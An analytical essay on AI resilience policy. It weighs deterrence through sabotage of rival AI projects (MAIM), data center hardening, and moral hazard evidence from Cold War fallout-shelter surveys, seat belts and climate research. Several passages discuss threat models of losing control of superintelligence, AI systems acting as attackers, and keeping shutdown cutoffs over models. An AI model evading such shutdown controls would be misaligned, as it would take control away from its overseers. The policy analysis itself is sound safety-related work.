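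Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), a civil defense proposal by the retired US Army officer George Franco, is fairly typical of what planners have in mind. Franco wants hospitals to be able to treat mass casualties even when their computer systems are damaged. He also wants companies to be able to run their equipment manually, which he thinks the operator of the Colonial Pipeline may have been unable to do when hackers attacked it in 2021. He points out that the usual American response to disasters, sending help from unaffected regions, might fail if an AI-enabled attack struck many regions at once. His list of possible attackers includes criminals, terrorists and AI systems themselves, as well as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The deterrence objection needs an answer for those four states.

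Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right with no realistic rehearsal, and even a perfect missile defense would not stop bombs that arrive by sea or are smuggled in. He worries more about individuals and small groups. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

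If Fearon is right, a country with well-patched hospital software and new vaccine factories remains almost as exposed to nuclear attack as before. Most AI resilience measures therefore give a nuclear-armed rival less reason for alarm than fallout shelters did, because shelters protected people from the weapons on which deterrence relied.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The objection has more force where states threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to building superintelligence on its own. The rival might use it to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it, which would endanger them all. Either prospect would give other governments a reason to stop the project early, for example by covertly spoiling a training run or destroying a data center.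 Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They think it will arise by default and want governments to make it more stable.

MAIM would be a form of prevention, since the fear of sabotage is supposed to discourage the most dangerous projects. Like nuclear deterrence, it depends on vulnerability, but it requires data centers rather than the population to stay vulnerable. A state could protect all its citizens without making its data centers any harder to sabotage.

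Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because it threatens to act first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear program, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The threat can therefore work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research by themselves and each generation builds a more capable one.

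They consider current AI projects easy to disrupt. The largest data centers take up too much space and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Most AI laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A country that tried to fix all of this would fall behind in research while it did so.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify AI projects. They propose putting data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and letting inspectors check what the computers are doing. They also want an escalation ladder that all sides know, so that a government can use mild sabotage to signal its objection before it considers missiles.

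They do not argue for leaving hospitals or power grids exposed. They say civilian defenses already lag behind attackers, and they see this as a reason to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. In their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they call for more resilient American supplies of chips and military technology, because the country depends on Taiwan for its AI chips.

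That recommendation partly conflicts with MAIM, because fragile chip supplies help make an AI project easy to stop. Following it might still make war less likely. The NonZero Newsletter argues that the logic of MAIM could make disabling Taiwan's chip factories a goal for China if the United States pulled well ahead in AI. China would gain less from this if American factories could replace the lost chips.

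### If a state hardens, hides or disperses its data centers

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state ignores this advice by protecting its AI projects from sabotage, and also refuses demands for transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider stronger action.

Hardening is weaker evidence than this suggests, because states have ordinary reasons for it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that the US government designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure and set minimum standards for their physical and digital security. It also recommends more data centers to provide spare capacity. A government could adopt all of these measures solely to protect against theft and terrorism.

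Weak security would also undermine nonproliferation, MAIM's companion policy, because if foreign saboteurs can get into a laboratory, someone can also steal a model from it. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that those who favor MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles. Those who would rather have the United States race ahead might harden data centers and learn to train models across many sites. If a state blocks cyberattacks but not missiles, a frightened rival may skip milder sabotage and launch missiles.

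The timing of hardening also affects the danger. Suppose China believes there is a 30% chance that a large American AI project is a bid for dominance, which would do China 100 units of harm. Attacking the project would do China 15 units of harm, mainly through retaliation. An attack would succeed 80% of the time against exposed data centers and 20% of the time against hardened ones. China can attack now, or wait a year to learn what the project is for and attack only if it is a bid for dominance. The table uses these invented numbers to show China's expected benefit from each choice.

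| American data centers | Attack now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, and will stay exposed | 9 | 19.5 |
| Exposed now, but hardened within the year | 9 | 1.5 |
| Already hardened | −9 | 1.5 |

If the data centers stay exposed, China is better off waiting, and there is a 70% chance that it will learn it has no reason to attack. If hardening is under way, China is better off attacking immediately, because a later attack will probably fail. Once the work is complete, China is again better off waiting, and an attack would barely be justified even if China were certain that the project was a bid for dominance. Hardening is therefore most dangerous while it is in progress, as evacuation was in the Cold War. A state can reduce this danger by building protection into new data centers before its rivals fear what they contain.

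The signal could still provoke an attack. If seeing the completed defenses raised China's estimate of the chance of a bid for dominance from 30% to 80%, attacking at once would have an expected benefit of 1, even with only a 20% chance of success. Hardening would also protect the project if China was right to fear it.

Hiding a project creates a different problem, because rivals who can't find it don't know whether to worry. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that some governments have responded to the threat of attack by hiding targets, fortifying them or placing them among civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite of this last response, which is to build in remote places. Mowshowitz also doubts that an agreement would hold, because a state could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

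Spreading an AI project across many sites would make it harder to stop, but it also has an ordinary economic purpose, since there may be no single place with enough electricity. A rival would watch for the ability to keep training one advanced model after losing several sites. Delaney suggests that this ability could let the United States carry on despite sabotage, but he also notes that computing power is still concentrated and that China might catch up while the United States prepares.

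Protection against foreign sabotage can also interfere with control at home. A data center with its own power supply and backup links would be harder for its government to cut off in an emergency, and a model running across many sites would be harder still. That would make it more difficult to carry out the shutdowns that backup food and power for the public are supposed to make possible. Builders could avoid this by including a cutoff that only the owner can use, if they planned for it from the start.

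### Resilience as an alternative to sabotage

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026) attributes the nuclear peace to each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. MAIM would instead have each side constantly ready to strike first.

His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The United States would gather better intelligence on Chinese AI and on signs of misuse or loss of control. It would keep investing so that it never fell far behind. The fourth and most important element is the resilience of AI infrastructure and society.

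Mazarr recommends much of what MAIM discourages for AI infrastructure. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend that infrastructure so that no rival could hope to destroy it. He also wants society to have stronger infrastructure, far better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services in a reduced state. He concedes that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the United States and its rival.

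In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however events unfold, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

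Neither proposal is a substitute for preventing dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the main danger is that any country might build an uncontrollable superintelligence. If they are right, protecting American data centers from attack would also protect the project they want to stop, while sending generators to hospitals would not. Both measures count as "resilience" in these proposals, but only protecting data centers conflicts directly with MAIM.

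Mazarr's comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness. A submarine that survives a first strike lets a country retaliate, but it doesn't usually let that country take over the world. If MAIM's supporters are right about what superintelligence can do, a superintelligence project that survives an attack might let its owner do that, so its ability to survive wouldn't reassure a rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can agree on limits that inspectors can check, so critics should not judge it by how closely it resembles nuclear deterrence. They also blame the race itself for the danger of a mistaken attack, because it would frighten states into sabotage even if nobody recommended it.

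RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to this last point. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate, and the paper's later models allow for that.

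### How sudden, and how credible

The choice between these strategies depends partly on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps that affect some fields much sooner than others. He thinks discoveries would take years to test and turn into products, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and note that leading AI companies are planning for such research.

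MAIM depends on AI advancing neither too fast nor too slowly. If the change took only days, rivals would have no time to respond. One critic, David Abecassis, fears this, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If the change were slow enough, a rival could copy the leader's advances and would have little reason to risk a war. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, currently lags by three months, which fits the view that the change will be gradual.

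Fearon's argument weakens the case for sabotage even if progress is sudden. A nuclear-armed country that lost the race could still deter an invasion, so it would not have to choose between sabotage and being conquered. But its leaders might not believe this. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar pattern in crisis exercises, where participants who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it an advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively.

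The other disagreement is over whether anyone would believe a threat of sabotage. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or that spies could tell when a project had become dangerous enough to justify war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that the threat may not deter a country from continuing, because giving in would mean losing its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack.

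Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a program. Repeated disruption would raise the program's costs and could push a country toward safer methods. The threat of sabotage can also work without specifying exactly what would trigger it, just as the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely which ones would bring a nuclear response. Mowshowitz cites a less encouraging precedent, North Korea, which correctly bet that no one would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb.

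Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. If hardened data centers halved the last of these probabilities, the total would fall to about 13%. These are one analyst's guesses, but on his figures this check on American AI would probably fail even without hardening, and hardening would weaken it further.

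If Mazarr is right that sabotage threats are not believable, there is little deterrence for hardening to undermine, although a frightened rival might still misread it. If progress is sudden and the threats are believable, hardening could remove one of the few ways an outsider can stop a reckless project. The deterrence objection is strongest in that case, but even then it barely applies to vaccine factories or backup generators.

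### What different measures could signal

The table below is an analysis based on these arguments. No one has tested how governments would interpret most of these measures.

| Measure | What a rival could infer | Does it help the rival too? | Does it weaken a sabotage threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and air-filtration capacity | The country fears pandemics. A large stock of one unusual vaccine could suggest that it plans to use that pathogen. | Yes. Outbreaks spread less, and vaccine factories can export. | No |
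| DNA synthesis screening | The country fears bioterrorism. | Yes, since a pathogen released anywhere could reach the rival. | No |
| Patching hospitals and grids | The country fears criminals, or expects cyberattacks from states. | Partly. Patches for widely used software protect everyone who installs them, but they also close routes the rival's hackers might use. | Only indirectly, by making the country less afraid of a wider cyber conflict |
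| Manual fallbacks | The country expects its networks to fail, perhaps in a war. | A little, if the country shares its methods or becomes readier to shut down a dangerous AI. | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
| Data center hardening | The country fears theft or attack, or wants to protect a bid for dominance. | Partly, if it keeps dangerous models from terrorists. | Yes, directly |
| Dispersal of compute | The country needs more sites for electricity, or wants to keep training during an attack. | Very little | Yes, especially if one model can train across many sites |

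The entry on vaccines follows from Fearon's point that states are restrained from using biological weapons partly by the difficulty of keeping their own people from getting sick. A country that quietly vaccinated its soldiers against an obscure disease might seem to be removing that restraint. Air filters and factories that can make many kinds of vaccine are less suspicious because they protect against outbreaks of any origin. Filters also benefit other countries if cleaner air stops a disease before it crosses a border.

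The power grid is the closest civilian parallel to a Cold War shelter. If two rival governments each count on being able to black out the other's cities, a country that learns to restore its grid quickly reduces its rival's leverage. That country may then be more willing to sabotage the rival's AI, or to resist when the rival sabotages its own. But the rival would still have its nuclear weapons, which are a much stronger reason for caution. Leaving hospitals open to foreign hackers to reassure a rival would also leave them open to criminals.

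How a government describes a measure can change what a rival infers from it. Jackson's paper for RAND counts managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries. This framing may help persuade a finance ministry, but a foreign government could read it as evidence that backup generators are part of a plan to move faster. A health ministry's request for generators to keep patients alive would cause less alarm.

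Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, recognizes that a state can't make itself as hard to attack as possible and also reassure a rival by staying vulnerable. He still thinks many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, because protecting AI infrastructure gives a state much less offensive power than building missiles does. He is right about weapons, but his argument applies less well to data centers if the AI inside could become a weapon.

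### Openness and shared measures

Sharing a defense makes it harder to mistake for preparation to attack. A country can publish its software patches, sell vaccines abroad and invite others to adopt the same rules for DNA orders. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States talk with other countries, including adversaries, about how to respond to AI incidents. Fearon thinks the United States and China may share an interest in containing AI-designed pathogens, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he warns that researchers benefit from wide access to the AI tools that can design pathogens, which makes limits on those tools harder to monitor.

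Sharing also has risks, because an attacker could use a detailed account of which hospitals can work without a network to identify the vulnerable ones. Governments can reduce this danger by sharing designs and training while keeping local weaknesses secret.

Openness is much harder for data centers. Also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so an inspector would need access to algorithms and data that could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to give military AI systems distinct hardware or other visible markers. If that worked, a rival would have less reason to fear a hardened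 data center that lacked the markers.

A state might also combine hardening with inspection. It could announce the work in advance, explain that it was meant to keep out thieves, and let inspectors confirm that no AI was conducting research by itself. This would answer part of the complaint from Hendrycks and Khoja, who are most alarmed by a state that hardens its projects and refuses transparency. In the earlier example, China would also have more reason to wait because it would know more about the project's purpose. But if the inspectors found something dangerous, China could no longer stop it with a modest cyberattack. Any inspection agreement would need to require the owner to shut the project down, and China would have to trust the owner to comply.

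## Whether protection makes leaders and the public accept more risk

Protection causes moral hazard in two steps. People feel safer, and then accept a risk they would otherwise have refused. Surveys from the early 1960s, when Americans were arguing about fallout shelters, contain a good deal of evidence for the first step and very little for the second.

Three groups could become less careful as AI resilience improves. Each would take a different kind of risk, so different evidence would count.

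| Group | Risk it might accept | Evidence that protection was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Weaker rules for AI companies | People chosen at random to learn about protective measures support prevention less than people who learn nothing |
| Political leaders | Threatening a rival, or letting a dangerous AI project continue | Records of leaders choosing the riskier course because they expected the country to survive it |
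| AI developers | Releasing a model they would otherwise have held back | A release decision that relies on defenses outside the company |

Evidence about how the public, political leaders or AI developers respond to protection doesn't transfer easily from one group to another. Public complacency matters mainly if governments respond to it, whereas a developer can release a model without asking anyone. The evidence on political leaders comes mostly from the inconclusive Cold War debate over whether civil defense emboldens them, so the better evidence concerns the public.

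### Shelter owners and a first strike

The largest survey on whether shelter owners favored war found something close to the opposite of an April 1963 Science News headline, "Shelter Owners Pro-War". For the survey, reported in *The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, 1963), interviewers questioned 3,514 adults in eight American cities by telephone in December 1961, a few months after President Kennedy had urged families to prepare. They asked people to suppose they had become convinced that Russia would start a war, and then to say how they felt about the United States striking first.

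| | Has a shelter | Plans to build one | Has thought about it or looked into it | Has done neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 1.4% | 7% | 40% | 52% |
| Favors striking first | 41% | 46% | 52% | 50% |
| Opposes striking first | 55% | 43% | 35% | 36% |
| Thinks a major war with Russia is likely | 43% | 38% | 37% | 31% |
| Thinks they could protect themselves from fallout if bombs fell on or near their community | 69% | 57% | 40% | 26% |

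Shelter owners felt better protected than other people, which is the first step of moral hazard, but they were less willing to attack. The sample included only about 49 owners, so each one counts for two percentage points. The nine-point gap between owners and people with no interest in shelters in support for a first strike could easily be due to chance, but the 19-point gap in opposition to one probably isn't.

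The shelter owners' sense of safety also had limits. About 65% of them thought they could do something to protect themselves from the blast of a nearby bomb, compared with 20% of people with no interest in shelters. Yet 72% of owners expected fallout to kill them or make them sick even if the bombs landed elsewhere, about the same share as in the other groups. People who expect to be harmed even with a shelter have little reason to become reckless.

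The question was also narrow. Respondents had to assume that war was coming, so it measured only their views on who should shoot first. Someone could oppose a first strike and still want the president to take a harder line over Berlin, which is closer to what critics of civil defense feared.

In *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue*, Levine and Modell (1964) asked more about the use of force. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center spoke to 1,828 people in nine communities in the northeastern United States in early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. The researchers had searched local building inspectors' files for people who had taken out shelter permits, and interviews were completed in 76 homes that had a shelter.

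Shelter builders were more likely than others to consider armed force a valid instrument of national policy, while people without shelters tended to see it as an evil that nations should give up. Builders did not favor a preventive attack, but they also didn't want the country to promise never to launch one, because they thought the promise would reduce its leverage. This is the best evidence that protection makes people accept more risk, though it shows support for deterrence more than a desire for war.

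Many of the shelters offered too little protection to justify taking much more risk. Only half met the government's structural standards, thirteen had ventilators, and eight had radiation detectors. Few owners were very confident that their shelters would save them.

### Support for arms control

If protection makes people careless about prevention, those who want shelters should care less about limiting weapons. Levine and Modell asked about a strong world organization that could guarantee limits on the use of force, and shelter builders supported it as strongly as everyone else. But builders tended to reject spending money on curing diseases instead of on arms. They seem to have objected to disarming alone, but not to arms control that would also bind other countries.

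A national survey found the same among supporters of civil defense in general. Nehnevajsa (1966), in *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context*, analyzed interviews with 1,497 people and found that those who fervently wanted disarmament favored civil defense as much as others did. Most Americans evidently saw no conflict between the two. Opposition to civil defense had stayed at around 10% since 1950, through several crises and changes of president, and the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests had no great effect on these attitudes.

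A small group did see a conflict between protection and prevention. *Orientations Toward Community and Private Shelter Systems* (Mast, 1967) reports that more than 80% of Americans favored community shelters between 1960 and 1966, and that the firmest opponents were fairly well-educated professionals, mostly men in large cities, with strong views on war and peace. The people most likely to campaign for prevention may therefore also be the most likely to think that resilience undermines it, even if the wider public doesn't.

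Support for shelters was shallow, though. Only three people in Levine and Modell's main sample mentioned civil defense without prompting when asked about the problems facing their town or the nation. Someone who favors shelters but never thinks about them unless an interviewer brings them up is unlikely to become careless because of them. These surveys are therefore a weak test of what would happen if a government built protection that people noticed and trusted. The Office of Civil Defense also paid for all three studies and reviewed the reports before publication, although Levine and Modell describe the work as free of restrictions.

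Levine and Modell also interviewed 110 local leaders, including mayors, police chiefs and clergymen. Seven in ten favored shelters, compared with six in ten of the public. The leaders worried less about war and thought it less likely, but they were more realistic about what an attack would do to their own towns. This doesn't look like a false sense of security. But mayors don't decide whether to go to war, so these findings are weak evidence about presidents.

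### Why shelter owners can't settle the question

People chose whether to build a shelter, and those who did already differed from other people. In the Levine and Modell study, shelter builders were richer, better educated and better informed than their fellow townspeople, and far more likely to own a detached house. Brodie found that only 2.2% of a 1963 national sample of 1,434 people, or about 32 people, had a shelter.

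An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can distort a comparison. Suppose 30% of people accept the use of force, and 4% of them build shelters, while 1% of everyone else does. Out of 10,000 people, 120 who accept force and 70 who don't would own a shelter. About 63% of owners would accept force, compared with 29% of non-owners, even though owning a shelter changed nobody's mind.

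Selection can also hide a real effect. If unusually cautious people built shelters and then became less cautious, a survey might show no difference between them and their neighbors. So the low support for a first strike among Berlo's shelter owners doesn't prove that shelters had no effect on them.

Some evidence suggests that fear of war led people to want shelters. Levine and Modell asked people for their opinions on shelters before and after a series of questions about nuclear war, and support was higher afterward. About 8% of the main sample were still thinking seriously of building a shelter, while 11% had dropped the idea. Those who had dropped it cited the easing of world tensions about as often as the expense.

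Solomon (1963), a psychologist who testified to a House subcommittee that June, warned that merely taking part in a shelter program might also make people think war was imminent. Berlo found that shelter owners were the group most likely to expect a major war. This fits Solomon's warning, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that people who expected a war built shelters. If Solomon was right, the danger of civil defense was closer to fatalism than to complacency. He also testified that the public was firmly against shelters, which is hard to reconcile with the majorities in favor that Levine and Modell found a few months earlier.

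To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to interview the same people before and after they got a shelter and compare them with similar people who didn't get one. Better still, the government could have given shelters to families by lottery.

### Reassurance or alarm

Some historians say civil defense reassured people so that they would accept a dangerous policy, while others say it frightened them into opposing part of that policy.

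In *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (1993), the sociologist Guy Oakes describes how planners began preparing to mobilize the public for a third world war within months of Japan's surrender. Americans had not been bombed or invaded at home in the Second World War, so the planners had to get them to imagine an attack. His book *The Imaginary War* (1994) argues that deterrence needed a public that would tolerate the risk of nuclear war. Civil defense was a way to win that tolerance, because it taught people that they could survive an attack if they prepared and kept calm. Without some belief like this, deterrence might have seemed morally intolerable, since it put at risk the people it was supposed to protect.

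The surveys give this account some support. In the Levine and Modell study, only 35% of the townspeople thought people in their neighborhood would have at least an even chance of surviving a nuclear attack, but 71% thought so if those people were in fallout shelters.

It is less clear that this belief sustained support for deterrence. By early 1963, after eighteen months of intense public debate, a quarter of the townspeople had read or watched nothing about fallout shelters. Yet 71% believed that the United States could successfully defend itself against a missile attack. Most of them trusted the country's ability to deter an attack, or defenses that already existed. Their confidence seems to have come from the armed forces and had little to do with shelters. Oakes's evidence is strongest on what officials intended, which they may not have achieved.

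Heibel (2023), in *Unintended Protection Factor*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, gives the other account. The government sent out booklets, held seminars and ran design competitions to persuade people to build shelters, and to do so it had to explain fallout. Heibel argues that citizens then used this knowledge to oppose the government's nuclear tests, which were spreading fallout over the United States in peacetime. Public objections to the tests were negligible in the early 1950s and very loud by the early 1960s, and the superpowers banned atmospheric tests in 1963.

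The order of events fits this explanation, but people could also learn about fallout from news of the tests and from scientists who campaigned against them. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), describes a nationwide fallout scare and cites a history of the test-ban debate that begins in 1954, seven years before Kennedy's shelter campaign. Official information may have added to alarm that had already begun. Heibel relies mainly on government records and Chicago-area newspapers, which can show what people read and wrote but not how many changed their minds because of a booklet.

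Levine and Modell offer a partial check on Heibel's argument. People who knew more about nuclear matters were less likely to favor shelters. Among poorer and less educated people, those who had seen more media coverage of shelters liked them more, while among richer and better educated people, those who had seen more liked them less, except that readers of pamphlets and booklets were more favorable. Levine and Modell suspected that people mostly found support for what they already believed. The same official message could therefore have calmed one audience and alarmed another, and each historian could be right about part of the public.

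If Oakes is right, a government could use advice on surviving an AI-enabled attack to make people accept AI development they would otherwise resist. But if Heibel is right, the same advice could increase demands for limits on AI, because the government would have to explain what AI systems can do.

The content of the warning probably matters. Concern about fallout drew people's attention to nuclear testing because testing was a visible source of fallout and their own government could stop the tests. A leaflet telling families to keep three days of water at home doesn't identify a source of danger, whereas one explaining that an AI model could help someone make a pathogen gives readers reason to ask why companies are allowed to release such a model. This suggests that a resilience campaign is less likely to weaken prevention if it clearly explains what causes the danger. The Cold War evidence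 is too loose to show how large the effect would be.

### Drivers, cyclists and the climate

Better tests of moral hazard come from other fields. Road safety has the longest record, partly because researchers can count deaths. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that American law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of this benefit. Some of his data showed fewer deaths inside cars, but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

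Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav ran a test of this kind in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using data on seat belt use across the United States. They found that seat belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more dangerous.

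Cyclists show a similar pattern. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Many of the studies found that helmeted cyclists rode more safely, but this may again reflect selection, because careful people are more likely to wear helmets.

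This work suggests that people sometimes take more risk when they are protected, but seldom enough to cancel the benefit of the protection. The comparison with AI is weakest on who gets hurt. Even a driver wearing a seat belt has a strong reason to be careful, because he may die in a crash. An AI company that releases a dangerous model mostly endangers other people, so its position is closer to that of Peltzman's drivers in relation to pedestrians.

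Climate policy is a closer analogy for how the public might respond. Campaigners long worried that talk of adapting to climate change or artificially cooling the planet would make people less willing to cut emissions. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who hears about these alternatives, which removes the selection problem that makes the shelter surveys unreliable.

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence found that considering local adaptation to climate change made people more willing to mitigate it (*Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, 2014). Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz found a similar result for geoengineering (*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, 2016). In their experiment, more than 650 people in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who first learned about a proposal to cool the planet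 by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere offset more than the rest, apparently because they saw the proposal itself as a threat.

Other research has found some moral hazard. *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai et al., 2017) surveyed 984 American adults online and told some of them about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Reading about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. The effect was stronger among conservatives. In some cases the information also raised support in other ways, which partly offset the drop.

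The results may differ because the remedies are different. Spraying particles into the sky sounds alarming, and planning for floods reminds people that floods are coming, while removing carbon dioxide sounds more like a solution. If AI resilience works the same way, a drill for running a hospital without computers would tend to raise concern about AI, while a promise that defensive AI will catch every attack would tend to lower it. The promise is riskier, particularly if it is false.

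A researcher could run the same kind of experiment on AI. One group would read about vaccine stockpiles and backup power, another about the danger alone, and a third about something unrelated. All three would say whether they supported licensing for advanced models. The danger-only group is necessary because an article on resilience usually describes the danger too, and reading about the danger could push opinion in the opposite direction from reading about the protection. To reliably detect a drop in support from 60% to 55%, the researcher would need about 1,500 people in each group, roughly thirty times the number of shelter owners in Berlo's survey.

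Even a clear result would not show how much the probability of catastrophe would change. In the earlier example with two kinds of catastrophe, a 13% rise in the probability of both was enough to cancel the benefit of resilience. A five-point drop in support for licensing might cause a rise of that size, or none at all if legislators ignored it.

### AI developers and private bunkers

For developers, the best evidence would be a case where a company released a model because outsiders had become better able to cope with it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after Project Glasswing began. The company may have responsibly waited for the defenses, or the defenses may have made it comfortable with a release it should have delayed further, which would be moral hazard. The dates fit both explanations, so to judge between them an outsider would need to know what the company would have done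 without Glasswing.

Technology executives' private shelters are a different kind of protection. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025), a Futurism article, collects several reports about them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls his underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii a "little shelter".

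Leaders who can protect themselves may accept more risk on behalf of people who remain exposed. Suppose an executive cares only about personal consequences, would gain 5 units from releasing a model, and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The executive will release the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. A bunker that halves the personal loss raises that limit to 10%. Everyone else then faces up to twice the risk with no more protection than before.

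Public resilience that halved the loss for everyone, including the executive, would also raise the limit to 10%. But the public's expected loss at that limit would be no higher than before, because a catastrophe would be twice as likely but do half as much damage. Shared protection therefore does much less harm than private protection, even when it leads the executive to accept just as much risk. This holds only if the protection works for both the executive and the public. Neither kind of protection would do much against a catastrophe that society couldn't recover from, but an executive who wrongly trusted a bunker would still take the extra risk.

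The evidence that any of this has happened is very weak. Harrison Dupré took Sutskever's remark from a journalist's book, and the remark may have been partly a joke. Altman was speaking six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zuckerberg denies that his shelter is for doomsday, and the report doesn't link it to any decision about AI. The shelter surveys also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the people who prepare for a disaster are those who worry about it and have money. Harrison Dupré notes that Altman and Sutskever have both publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

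Showing moral hazard would require evidence that executives with shelters approved riskier releases than executives without them, or that an executive became less cautious after building one. Too few people make such decisions for a survey to show either pattern, but internal records might if a court or legislature obtained them.

The typical family shelter from the 1960s in the Levine and Modell study had room for eight, more than the builder's own family. Most owners expected to admit as many neighbors as they could, and only a few endorsed using force to keep people out.

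## Who pays for resilience, and whether it displaces prevention

Resilience could weaken prevention even if it makes nobody more reckless, because the two may compete for the same money. There is little sign of such competition in 2025 and 2026. Most of the money for resilience was new, and the British government raised spending on both at the same time. But the totals are hard to compare, and the largest figure cited, a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, covers much more than resilience.

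### The OpenAI Foundation's pledge

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, describes the $25 billion on its website as an initial commitment to two programs, "AI Resilience" and "Life Sciences and Curing Diseases," but doesn't say how much each will get. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, wrongly assigns all of it to resilience. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* correctly describes it as money for health research and AI resilience, and adds that the Foundation hasn't said how quickly it will make the grants.

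The grants so far are much smaller. In mid-2026, OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half a percent of the pledge. The Foundation had announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and in September Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. On these figures, funding for life sciences was well ahead of funding for resilience.

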